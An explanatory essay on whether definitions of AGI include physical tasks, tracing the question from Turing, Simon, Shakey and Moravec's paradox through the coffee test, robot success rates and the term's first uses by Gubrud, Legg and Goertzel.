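# Defining AGI by cognitive tasks alone, and what robotics shows about the physical ones

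## What definitions of AGI count as a task

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would perform at or above human level across a wide range of tasks. The word "general" distinguishes it from narrow systems such as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov but could only play chess. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies have announced that they intend to build AGI, but it has no agreed definition, which is the starting point of *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind talk of AGI. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that people in the field hotly debate whether the term has any coherent meaning.

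One way definitions of AGI differ is in whether they require physical skill, the ability to do physical tasks. A physical task is complete only when a body or machine has moved or changed something, as in washing a dish. A cognitive task, such as translating a letter or checking a proof, is one that a person or machine can complete by taking in and giving out information, without moving anything in the world. Typing a translation still counts as cognitive, because the keys only pass on information and a program can do without them.

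### Four scopes

The broadest definitions count every human task. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". In 2005 Nils Nilsson, another early leader of the field, proposed an "employment test", which measures progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. He used paid jobs as a sample of the things humans can do, and he counted manual jobs equally. His list, which Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces, includes the programmer, the paralegal and the proofreader as well as the dishwasher, the roofer's helper and the home health aide. He expected colleagues to call the test far too difficult, and he answered that humans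 do all of those things.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) adopts Nilsson's test as a working definition, although it concedes that probably nobody could pass vocational exams for a long list of jobs. It argues that a machine with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep could train itself in each job far faster than a person could.

A second scope is economically valuable work. OpenAI's 2018 Charter has the best-known version, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This doesn't exclude manual labour, since plumbers and cooks earn wages. It does exclude unpaid tasks, and "most" allows a system to fall short at some paid ones. A system that outperformed humans only at office work could qualify if office work made up more than half of the total. The definition doesn't specify whether to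 measure that total in jobs, hours or wages, and the choice may change the answer.

The third scope, cognitive tasks, is now the most common. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, says in its briefing *AGI* that the term is commonly defined as a system that matches or exceeds humans across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has spoken of "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". The 2023 paper "Levels of AGI", by researchers at his company, grades systems on "non-physical tasks".

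The narrowest scope is work that a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. This includes most cognitive tasks, but not all of them. A mediator who reads the mood of a room, for example, does cognitive work away from any screen. A camera and a microphone would make some of that work possible through a computer, so the border between computer work and cognitive work depends on the equipment. METR's working definition falls close to this border. It covers AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on complex projects that last months, and METR's examples (software, legal analysis, finance, product design) are largely desk work.

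A few definitions name no tasks. METR mentions one that requires $100 billion in profits and another that requires 10 per cent growth in world GDP. These leave open whether any of the profit or growth has to come from robots.

### Mitchell's historical claim

In 2024, Scientific American reported Mitchell's explanation of how the narrower definitions of AGI came to prevail. Reasoning like an adult is easier for machines than perceiving and moving like a small child, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. According to Mitchell, once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to manipulate objects, common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world. AGI came to mean mastering cognitive tasks, and later doing whatever a person could do at an online computer.

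The account claims that definitions of AGI first included physical tasks and later dropped them, and that the reason was that robots were failing. The wording is the reporter's paraphrase, not a quotation, so the "when" that joins the two claims is limited evidence that one caused the other. Speaking on the radio in Science Friday's *‘Artificial General Intelligence’ Is Apparently Coming. What Is It?* (2025), Mitchell made a weaker claim. She called "cognitive tasks" a caveat that companies attach to the goal of doing everything humans do, so that fixing the plumbing or reroofing a house does not count. She did not blame robots for the caveat. She did predict that people would try to redefine AGI "into existence" because the word had acquired such cachet, which is a different motive for narrowing a definition.

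Good evidence for the causal claim would be a person or organisation removing physical work from their definition of AGI and giving the trouble with robots as the reason. Cognitive-only definitions from before the failures would count against the claim. So would later ones justified in another way, such as that software is easier to test or that dexterity was never part of intelligence. Dates alone will settle little, because robots already had trouble handling objects when the term AGI came into use, so almost any definition of AGI came after robot failures. Stated reasons are better evidence, though people do not always give them.

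*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), an article from the early AGI community, offers mixed evidence. It sets out a roadmap that grew from a workshop in October 2009. Its goal is human-level performance "in the full breadth of cognitive and intellectual abilities", which sounds like the third scope. It also allows researchers to "finesse" visual perception and fine motor control by substituting an approximation or even a human helper, because nobody had solved those problems and other research should not have to wait. That is very nearly the reason Mitchell's account requires, but it applies to interim experiments and not to the definition of the goal. The article also adopts Nilsson's employment test as its pragmatic goal and includes a robot among its tests, so it would be a stretch to call this a definition that robot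 failures narrowed.

Robots have since improved at folding laundry, one of the chores Scientific American used to illustrate the paradox in 2024. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, December 2026) reported that they were beginning to manage it. This progress is relevant to whether the proposed reason for the definitions still holds, but not to whether it was the reason, which depends on what people believed when they wrote them.

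### The coffee test

The coffee test is usually credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but in a July 2007 PC World interview he only expressed doubt that a robot would ever be able to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. A participant in the 2009 workshop turned this doubt into a test and, in Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, recommended it for "embodied AGI", meaning AGI with a body through which it senses and acts. The credit to Wozniak still has some basis, because Assembly Magazine reports that he challenged entrepreneurs to build a robot that could brew a perfect cup of coffee in his house.

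In the rules Adams and colleagues published, the robot starts at the door of a typical house or apartment, where it must ring or knock, explain itself and wait to be invited in. It must then find the kitchen, the equipment and the supplies, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. The householder has no connection with the robot's makers and no special knowledge of robotics.

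The argument for the coffee-making test is that kitchens, coffee machines and containers differ too much for engineers to program every sequence of movements in advance, though they might hand-code any one of the skills involved. The only practical approach, on this argument, is to build a robot that can learn, and such a robot could learn other chores too. The proposed standard is a 10-year-old, who could make coffee in the vast majority of houses after about a week of practice in various homes.

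Earlier AI milestones give some reason to doubt that a robot that passes the coffee test would be generally intelligent. MIRI notes that leading researchers once saw grandmaster chess as a sign of general intelligence, and that a self-driving car might have looked like one in the 1960s. But a narrow program mastered chess, and Google's car relied on precise maps of almost every road, made beforehand. A robot might use a similar shortcut to pass the coffee test.

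The test is a useful worked example whether or not it proves generality, because one short errand contains both cognitive and physical tasks. The errand has seven parts, which the four scopes treat differently.

| Part of the errand | Every human task | Economically valuable work | Cognitive tasks | Work at a computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the request | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
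| Finding the kitchen | Counts | Counts | Choosing where to look counts; walking there does not | Counts only if someone supplies pictures |
| Recognising an unfamiliar machine | Counts | Counts | Counts, unless it requires handling the machine | Counts if a picture is enough |
| Planning | Counts | Counts | The order of steps counts; guiding the arm is doubtful | The order of steps counts |
| Grasping | Counts | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
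| Pouring | Counts | Counts | Judging when to stop is doubtful; the movement does not count | Does not count |
| Recovering from a spill | Counts | Counts | Noticing it and choosing a remedy count; wiping does not | Counts only as advice, from pictures |

The entries under economically valuable work assume that someone, such as a housekeeper, is paid to make the coffee. Strictly, householders who make their own coffee are not doing economically valuable work. A definition can also count part of the errand as a task without requiring a system to do it. OpenAI's definition requires only "most" economically valuable work, so a system could fail the whole errand and still be AGI if it did enough other work.

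In an informal experiment, Phil, a user of the forum LessWrong, photographed a London flat and followed directions for making coffee from Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model from the company Anthropic. The model chose three wrong rooms before it found the kitchen. It mistook a saucepan for a kettle and cocoa for instant coffee, but corrected the second mistake when it saw a closer photograph. When the stove released gas without lighting, the model told Phil to turn the knob off at once. The coffee got made with generous help from Phil, who once guessed what an unclear direction meant instead of asking, and finally moved the pan to the lit burner. A single trial cannot reliably measure what models can do, but most of the errors came in parts of the task that a cognitive-only definition counts, and Phil did all the grasping and pouring.

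Some entries in the table are hard to classify as cognitive or physical. Finding the kitchen takes memory as well as movement. Alper Canberk of the home-robot company Sunday Robotics says in WFTV's *Home robots still struggle with real-world navigation and tasks* that planning a path and avoiding obstacles are only part of the difficulty. A robot also has to remember rooms and objects that have left its camera's view. Recognising a machine can involve a physical act, because pressing a button is often the quickest way to learn what it does. Planning is ambiguous too, since Adams and colleagues use the word for everything from the order of the brewing steps to the path of the robot's arm.

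Pouring is harder still to divide into cognitive and physical parts. Someone who pours watches the level rise and slows the hand in response, and the judgement is of little use if it arrives a second late. The judging can be called cognitive and the tilting physical, but when a model sends written advice to a human helper, the helper does both. Recovery from a spill is easier to divide once the coffee is on the floor, but while the cup is still tipping, it presents the same problem as pouring.

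### Policies, teleoperation and success rates

A robot usually does this moment-by-moment work with a policy, a learned rule that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* describes the common arrangement, in which the policy sits between a language model and the motors and needs large amounts of example data for training.

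Much of that data comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) features a man who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee through a robot to train it. Companies also use teleoperation for actual work. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that buyers of NEO, a home robot from 1X, can book a remote expert for unfamiliar chores. A video of a robot making coffee is therefore not evidence of a capable policy unless we know that a person wasn't controlling the robot.

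One good film also doesn't show how often the robot fails. In *The age of household robots might finally be here*, Jacobs describes Memo, a wheeled robot from Sunday Robotics, filling, tamping and locking an espresso filter, placing a cup and serving the drink. That covers much of the physical side of the errand, but only in one kitchen and one demonstration.

A robot's success rate, the share of trials in which it completes its task, means little unless the task and conditions are stated. Berliner Zeitung cites an evaluation by the nonprofit RoboCurve in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, controlling two robot arms, put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but completed a harder task in only 2 of 20. In September 2026, the robotics company Figure reported a 56 per cent success rate for its Helix 2.5 system across 30 homes new to the robot. Its robots made beds, folded towels and tidied living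 rooms, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. Neither these trials nor RoboCurve's involved making coffee. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that Figure's results are company figures without independent peer review.

A robot's success rate on a whole task is lower than its rate on each part because the probabilities of success multiply. If a robot completed each of the seven parts of the coffee errand 90 per cent of the time, with failures independent and no retries, it would serve the coffee in 0.9⁷ of trials, or about 48 per cent. A robot that notices a failed grasp and tries again can do much better with the same hands.

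## Early tests of machine intelligence and early robots, 1950–1997

### Turing's test

The best-known test of machine intelligence does not require a body. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing described an "imitation game" in which an interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions.

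Turing thought the imitation game had the advantage of drawing "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities ...". He did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty competition, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Players could boast about their strength or heroism, but the interrogator could not ask for "practical demonstrations".

Turing acknowledged that nobody could make a material indistinguishable from human skin, but he saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in it even if someone invented one. This counts against Mitchell's account, in which the failures of robots led people to define AGI by cognitive tasks, because Turing left the body out even when he imagined the engineers succeeding. However, his examples are looks, speed and strength. He did not discuss whether a machine that could write a sonnet but not pick up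 a cup would lack some part of intelligence.

Turing meant passing the imitation game to be good evidence of thinking, not a definition of it. He conceded that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking but was so unlike human thought that the machine would lose, so failing proved little.

To build a machine that could pass his test, Turing suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. The machine would have no legs, so it couldn't do chores such as filling the coal scuttle, and it might have no eyes. Turing thought it could still be educated, citing the deaf and blind American writer Helen Keller as evidence that education needs only some means of two-way communication. But Keller learned her first words through touch, using her hands, so her case shows that a pupil can learn without sight and hearing, not that communication alone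 is enough.

At the end of the paper, Turing hoped that machines would compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields" and considered where to start. Many people favoured a very abstract activity, such as chess. Another option was to give the machine the best sense organs available and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. Turing didn't know which was right and recommended trying both. The sense organs would help link symbols to the things they stand for, which later writers call grounding, but the goal was still intellectual.

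### Forecasts with and without bodies

Several other early goals for AI were about mental work. In a lecture written in 1957, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, anticipated machines that could handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied", as Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) recounts. The 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field had a similar agenda. In a later history, the roboticist Brooks picks out topics from the workshop's proposal that include language, creativity and forming abstractions from sensor readings, but nothing that would need hands.

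Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, and found other examples. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In 1967 Marvin Minsky predicted that within a generation few "compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines. Good's definition is the more useful evidence because it states what would count as success, includes only intellectual activities, and was written before research robots had much chance to fall short of expectations.

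Simon's most famous forecast included physical work, predicting that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". People often date it to 1965, when his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* came out, but he wrote the essay containing it in 1960. As Muehlhauser shows, Simon qualified the forecast in the next sentence, where he expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that involve handling rough and irregular surroundings, including some manual work and the operation of earth-moving equipment.

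According to the economic principle of comparative advantage, workers should do what they are relatively best at, even if someone else is better at everything. Suppose a machine were a hundred times as productive as a person at bookkeeping and twice as productive at digging. It would still make sense for the machine to do the bookkeeping and the person to dig. Simon could therefore believe both that machines would be able to do all work and that people would still do much of the manual work.

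Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes Simon's list of what people did best in 1960. The list starts with the use of the brain as a flexible problem-solver, followed by the flexible use of the senses and hands, and then the use of legs "on rough terrain as well as smooth". Simon thus expected hands and legs to be among the last things machines would replace, but he still included physical work in his forecast.

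The other often-cited forecast comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article that quotes Minsky as promising a machine that could grease a car and have a fight within three to eight years. Minsky disputed the quotation. According to histories that Muehlhauser cites, he wrote a long rebuttal when the article appeared, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser could not find a copy of the rebuttal, and Minsky may have misremembered his 1970 views. But the article has other faults, including the name "Ronald Turing" for Alan Turing, and Bertram Raphael, one of the scientists it describes, said that many of its quotations were imaginary or badly out of context.

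The car-greasing machine therefore doesn't prove how AI researchers defined their goal in 1970. Even without it, Simon's essay is a clear example of a forecast that included physical work, but such broad goals existed alongside narrower ones from the beginning. Mitchell's claim that physical tasks came first and then disappeared is too simple for these decades.

### Shakey and SHRDLU

Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute developed Shakey, the robot in the *Life* article, between 1966 and 1972. It was a tall box on wheels with a television camera, a range finder and whiskers that detected bumps. It had no arm, so it could move objects only by pushing them. Its computer was much too large for it to carry, so a radio link connected the two. The original proposal, partly reproduced in Cyberneticzoo's *1967 – "Shakey"*, aimed to develop automata that could gather information in a hostile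 environment in the 1970s.

Shakey's programs carried out a task in roughly these steps:

1. An operator typed in a goal, such as having two boxes side by side.
2. The computer consulted its model of the rooms, a set of logical statements about where the robot was, which doors joined which rooms and where the boxes stood.
3. A planning program called STRIPS looked for a sequence of actions that would make the goal true.
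4. Lower-level routines turned each action into movements of the wheels and chose a route around known obstacles.
5. The computer estimated the robot's position from the turning of its wheels. Because small errors built up, it used camera pictures of landmarks, such as the bottom edges of walls, to correct the estimate.
6. After each action, an executive program called PLANEX compared the updated model with what the rest of the plan required. If something had gone wrong, it could repeat an action or ask for a new plan.

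STRIPS described each action with three lists: the conditions that had to hold beforehand, the statements the action would make true, and the statements it would make false. To get one box next to another, it worked backwards from that goal to an action that would achieve it, which was pushing. Pushing required the robot to be beside the box, so this became a new goal. If the box was in another room, the robot first had to go through a door. STRIPS continued in this way until it reached an action whose conditions were already true, and the plan ran forwards from that action to the original goal.

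This was a real physical task, but the researchers had prepared the rooms to make it possible. The objects were large boxes and wedges with plain flat faces. Dark baseboards against light walls made the edges of a room easier to find in a poor television picture. There was no clutter on the floor, nothing soft or fragile to handle, and no stairs. For the coffee errand, Shakey could do a version of finding the kitchen and planning the steps, and could recover from some mistakes, but it could not grasp or pour anything.

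Even Shakey's driving was limited. The *Life* reporter described it rolling down a corridor and inspecting rooms, but Raphael said the team was changing computers at the time and never demonstrated anything for the reporter. The historian Daniel Crevier, whom Muehlhauser quotes, wrote that the robot could barely get along a straight corridor.

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) between 1968 and 1970, looked far more capable. A user typed instructions in ordinary English to move coloured blocks and pyramids on a table, and the program carried them out, moving other blocks out of the way when necessary. It could work out from the conversation which block "it" meant, ask about an unclear instruction, and explain an earlier move by stating the goal it served.

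However, SHRDLU's arm, table and blocks were all simulated. Its database contained every block's exact shape, colour and position, so the program didn't have to find blocks with a camera. Every grasp it commanded worked, and no block slipped or turned out to be heavier than expected. SHRDLU therefore did only cognitive tasks, although they were about a physical scene.

SHRDLU depended on its tidy surroundings as much as Shakey did. Winograd had supplied the meanings of its words and all the facts about its blocks by hand, and nobody managed to extend the method to open-ended conversation about the world. Comparing the two systems therefore doesn't show that thinking was easy and only the body was hard.

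### The Lighthill report

In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a survey of AI that it had commissioned from the applied mathematician James Lighthill. He divided the field into advanced automation, computer studies of the brain and nervous system, and a category B, for both "bridge" and "building robots", that was supposed to connect the other two. Lighthill thought that automation and brain research had worthwhile aims of their own, but that building robots had been disappointing and had not been justified as a bridge between them.

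He complained that most robots operated in something like a child's world, where they played games, did puzzles and built towers of blocks. In a televised debate that year, he called the general-purpose robot a mirage. His main technical explanation was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as its problem gets larger. If a robot has ten possible actions at each step, there are a hundred sequences of two actions and ten billion sequences of ten.

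Lighthill was as disappointed with general-purpose reasoning as with physical skill, so his report was not an early statement that robots lagged behind reasoning programs. He used the word "robot" broadly for machines that imitate human abilities, including chess programs and SHRDLU as well as machines with cameras and arms. The combinatorial explosion is also a problem of planning and search, not of motors or fingers.

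According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the report helped persuade the British government to end support for AI research in all but two universities. Accounts differ on how far funding fell elsewhere. By the end of the decade, researchers had become more careful about dates. John McCarthy, who had organised the Dartmouth workshop, kept the goal of domestic robots but said in 1978 that they were "anywhere from five to 500 years away".

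### Moravec's paradox

By the 1980s, programs could play good chess and give useful advice in narrow specialities, but robots still had trouble crossing a room. In 1979 the Stanford Cart, a camera-equipped vehicle that Hans Moravec had programmed, took about five hours to cross a room with chairs in it. Moravec's paradox comes from his book *Mind Children* (1988), in which he gives intelligence tests and draughts as examples of tasks that are easy for computers.

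Moravec explained this by evolution, in a passage that Narayanan quotes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. Animals that perceived and moved badly tended to die, so over about a billion years natural selection produced very effective machinery for seeing and moving. It works without our noticing, which makes the tasks feel easy. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Moravec thought it wasn't "all that intrinsically difficult", and that it seems hard only because we're not yet good at it.

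He also tried to estimate how much computation the unconscious machinery does. His starting point was the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because researchers understood it fairly well and could compare it with computer programs for detecting edges and motion. The retina delivers about a million image points, roughly ten times a second. If each point takes about 100 calculations, the total is

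10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ calculations per second.

The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec took 10,000 as a compromise between the two ratios, which gave ten trillion calculations per second for the whole brain. A typical research computer of the time performed about a million. On these figures, a robot that used one had a thousandth of the computing power of a single retina, and it needed some of that power for planning and movement.

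The calculation is very rough, and Moravec admitted that the conclusion was rash. Scaling by neurons would have given 10¹², and scaling by volume 10¹⁴. The calculation also assumes that the rest of the brain works about as efficiently as the retina. Still, it gives the paradox a second explanation, independent of evolutionary age, which is that perception may need far more calculation than chess. Turing had similarly guessed in 1950 that the higher kinds of thinking used only a very small fraction of the brain's storage and that visual impressions probably took up most of it.

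Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had described a similar pattern in 1961, saying that long calculations were easy for computers but that pattern recognition, judgement and insight were unusually difficult. His list, which Muehlhauser reproduces, differs from Moravec's because it includes judgement and insight, which are not ancient skills of perception and movement. Shannon divided tasks by whether anyone could reduce them to explicit steps.

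### Brooks, Harnad and the return of the body

Two well-known proposals from around 1990 included the body in their idea of intelligence, even though the difficulty of robotics gave people a reason to leave it out.

The title of Rodney Brooks's "Elephants Don't Play Chess" (1990) implies that an animal can have intelligence worth studying even if it cannot play a board game. Elephants find food, travel long distances and live in complicated groups. Brooks, who was then building robots at MIT, thought that AI research should have started with perception and movement. These took most of evolutionary history to develop, while language and expert reasoning appeared very late, so he expected the later abilities to be fairly simple once the earlier ones were in place.

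In 1962, Good similarly described the main problem as building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which cannot play draughts. He thought a machine with a baby's potential would cost many times more, but one with the potential of a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than that.

Brooks's practical complaint was about robots like Shakey, which built a model of the world, then made a plan, then acted. Much could go wrong with the model before the robot moved. He proposed connecting sensors to motors in layers that ran at the same time. The lowest layer might keep the robot from hitting obstacles, the next might make it wander, and another might send it towards distant places. Higher layers could override lower ones, but if they failed, the robot would still avoid obstacles. It needed no complete internal map, because it could sense its surroundings again whenever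 it needed information.

Brooks had working examples of his approach. Genghis, a six-legged robot, walked over uneven ground. Herbert wandered through the laboratory's offices and took drink cans from people's desks. The offices were in use, so Herbert's surroundings were much less orderly than Shakey's, but collecting a can takes very little planning. Brooks acknowledged that it was still unclear how far the approach would extend, and he hadn't shown that adding layers would eventually produce a machine that could follow a conversation or make coffee to someone's taste.

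Brooks wanted to change how intelligence was built. In papers from 1989 and 1991, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed a broader test for it, the Total Turing Test. To pass, a candidate must be able to do everything people can do with objects and other people in the real world, not just hold a written conversation. For example, it must recognise a cup, pick it up and talk about it in ways that people cannot tell from human behaviour. Harnad agreed with Turing that the candidate's appearance was irrelevant, but he thought its physical abilities mattered.

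Harnad argued that we judge whether other people have minds by everything they do, so picking out conversation alone is arbitrary. He was also replying to the philosopher John Searle, who had imagined a man in a room answering Chinese messages by following rules for symbols he doesn't understand. Searle argued that if the man can do everything the program does and still understand no Chinese, running the program is not enough for understanding. Harnad thought this argument worked against a system that only exchanged text, but not against a robot. A robot also needs cameras and other sensors that turn light or pressure into signals, and the man cannot do the sensors' work by manipulating symbols.

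The Total Turing Test is much harder to pass than the original and less convenient to run. An interrogator can finish a typed conversation in five minutes, but a fair test of everything a person can do has no obvious end. This is a practical reason to prefer text, whether or not physical skill is part of intelligence.

### Deep Blue

In a 1957 lecture, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Forty years later, in May 1997, Deep Blue beat the world champion, Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match.

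Deep Blue chose its moves mainly by search. It generated its own possible moves, Kasparov's possible replies, its answers to those replies and so on. It scored the position at the end of each sequence based on the pieces left, the safety of the kings and thousands of other features that IBM's team had programmed and adjusted with the help of grandmasters. It then worked backwards, assuming that each player would choose their best move, until it had a score for each move it could make now.

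Deep Blue could skip some branches of its search. If a move let Kasparov win its queen and a safer move was available, it didn't need to check whether he had an even better reply. Special chips helped it examine about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. IBM's programmers also gave it a library of openings, so it could start with moves that human players had already tested.

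Deep Blue's match against Kasparov didn't test whether a machine could move chess pieces. A member of IBM's team sat opposite Kasparov, moved the pieces for Deep Blue and entered his replies. This is often used to illustrate Moravec's paradox, since a small child can move a chess piece and almost nobody can beat Kasparov. But Novag had already sold a chess computer with its own mechanical arm in the early 1980s. The arm needed no general skill at handling objects, because its designers knew where every square was and what shape every piece had.

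IBM's Deep Blue played the whole game of chess, even though a human helper moved its pieces. Moving a piece only communicates the player's choice, which can also be sent by post, so chess is a cognitive task even when played on a wooden board.

### Objections to the paradox

In a January 2026 critique, the computer scientist Narayanan objects that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox. A proper test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for AI, and see whether the two are related. The result would depend on the sample, and he thinks AI researchers have in effect looked only at tasks they find interesting.

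He divides tasks into four groups. Some, such as playing football, are easy for people and hard for AI, and researchers like them because people show that they are possible. Others, such as searching the web, are hard for people and easy for AI, and companies invest in them because they are useful. Countless tasks, such as playing noughts and crosses or judging how bright a picture is, are easy for both, and nobody pays them much attention. Many others, such as predicting stock prices or reading an undeciphered script, are hard for both, and there is little progress to discuss. If we look only at the first two groups, it will seem that whatever is easy for people is hard for AI, and vice versa.

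An earlier essay, *Moravec's Paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, explains the same selection by memory, since we easily forget results that match our expectations. It lists simple arithmetic and repetitive labour among the tasks that are easy for both people and computers. Repetitive labour is a particularly good example because it shows that being physical did not by itself make a task hard for machines. Factory robots were already moving hot metal parts at General Motors in 1961, when chess programs were still weak.

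The objection succeeds against the popular version of the paradox, which says that what is hard for people is easy for machines and vice versa. The best reply is a weaker claim, made by Erdil (2024) in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, that the difficulty of a task for people "at best weakly correlates" with its difficulty for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but didn't match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. Many such mismatches are enough to support this claim, even though noughts and crosses is easy for both people and machines. But the claim also gives less guidance, because we can't predict from a weak correlation which task machines will master next.

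Another reply is specific to AGI. Most definitions of it compare machines with people, so they leave out tasks that no person can do. This excludes undeciphered scripts and many other tasks that are hard for both people and machines, for a reason other than researchers' taste. The tasks in Nilsson's employment test also depend much less on what AI researchers find interesting, because employers chose the jobs. A fair test of the paradox could use his list, which includes both dishwasher and proofreader.

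Moravec's evolutionary explanation has held up less well than the observation it was meant to explain. In a 1990s passage quoted in *Moravec's Paradox and self-driving cars* (Wei, 2014), the linguist Steven Pinker listed four abilities of a four-year-old that engineers had failed to reproduce: recognising a face, lifting a pencil, walking across a room and answering a question. Vision is hundreds of millions of years old, but Narayanan points out that computers improved dramatically at recognising objects around 2012, and that people stopped using vision as an example of the paradox. Language is recent by evolutionary standards, yet computers could play chess long before they could answer ordinary questions. Evolutionary age did not predict well which of Pinker's four abilities computers would master first.

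Narayanan suggests instead distinguishing closed domains, which have fixed and fully specified rules, from open ones, where almost anything may turn out to be relevant. This distinction fits Shannon's remark of 1961 and most of the machines of this period. Deep Blue and SHRDLU did cognitive tasks in closed domains, and factory robots did physical tasks in surroundings that engineers had made nearly as predictable. Shakey's prepared rooms were also close to a closed domain. In 1997, machines could neither hold an open-ended conversation nor work in an unfamiliar kitchen, although only the kitchen work required a body.

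## The first definitions of AGI and their tests, 1997–2015

### Gubrud's definition

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about the risk of war. Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, wrote it for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, which METR dates to November 1997. He feared that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would set off an arms race in which no country could safely fall behind.

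Gubrud defined AGI as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that people could use "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. He did not require them to be conscious or to copy the brain's design.

Whether Gubrud's definition includes physical work depends on which tasks need "a human intelligence". His examples are running a mine or a factory, piloting an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. Analysing data and planning are clearly cognitive tasks, but piloting is harder to classify because a pilot has to keep correcting the aircraft's movements. An AI could not replace a pilot if it could describe the right manoeuvre but not carry it out in time.

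Gubrud expected other machines to do the physical work. He wrote that people had long predicted mass unemployment and robot soldiers, but that "a general replacement for the human brain" had always been missing. With one, factories and armies could run without workers who get tired and go home. The most natural reading is that his definition includes controlling machines that do physical work but does not require having a body. In the coffee errand, it would cover guiding the arm as it grasps and pours, but not building an arm strong enough to lift the pot.

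This fits poorly with Mitchell's account, in which people dropped physical tasks from the definition because robots kept failing. Gubrud, who wrote the earliest known definition, thought the brain was the missing part. He cited Moravec's *Mind Children*, the book behind Moravec's paradox, for its forecast that computers would match human brains within a few decades, not for its warning that perception and movement are hard for machines.

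### Legg, Goertzel and the name

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, rather than Gubrud's paper, popularised the term. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he recalls that "in 2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful AI, with the working title "Real AI". In MIRI's interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel says he thought this too edgy because narrow AI is real too, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought it lacked pizazz but used it anyway, and learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

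It is less clear what the two men meant by the term at the time. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) dates the term's spread among computer scientists to 2001 and says that Legg and Goertzel described AGI as a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Legg co-wrote the paper, so this account is partly first-hand. But it was written more than twenty years later, and the texts the paper cites for the description are from 2008 and 2014.

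Goertzel's own account describes the scope more loosely, as "broad capabilities at the human level and beyond", and does not mention cognitive tasks. In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence* (2005), Goertzel and Pennachin complain of the "overwhelming dominance of narrow-AI". Their main contrast was with narrow systems, and a chess computer is narrow with or without a robotic arm to move the pieces.

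Goertzel liked that the name "AGI" echoed the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists infer from the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. A concept modelled on g would lean towards cognitive tasks from the start, for a reason unrelated to robots. But Goertzel mentioned the echo as an advantage of the name, not as a limit on what AGI should be able to do. He also thought the word "general" was flawed, because no real system could be good at everything.

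In 2012 Goertzel, one of the two people whom Morris and colleagues credit with the cognitive description of AGI, proposed a test that includes physical tasks. MIRI quotes him as saying he would accept that someone had created AGI when a robot could enrol at a human university, take classes "in the same way as humans" and get its degree. Much of a degree consists of reading, writing and exams, which a student could do from home, but a robot attending in person would also have to find the lecture hall and, in chemistry, handle glassware. Goertzel may have wanted the robot as convincing evidence of general intelligence, without thinking that every intelligent system needs a body.

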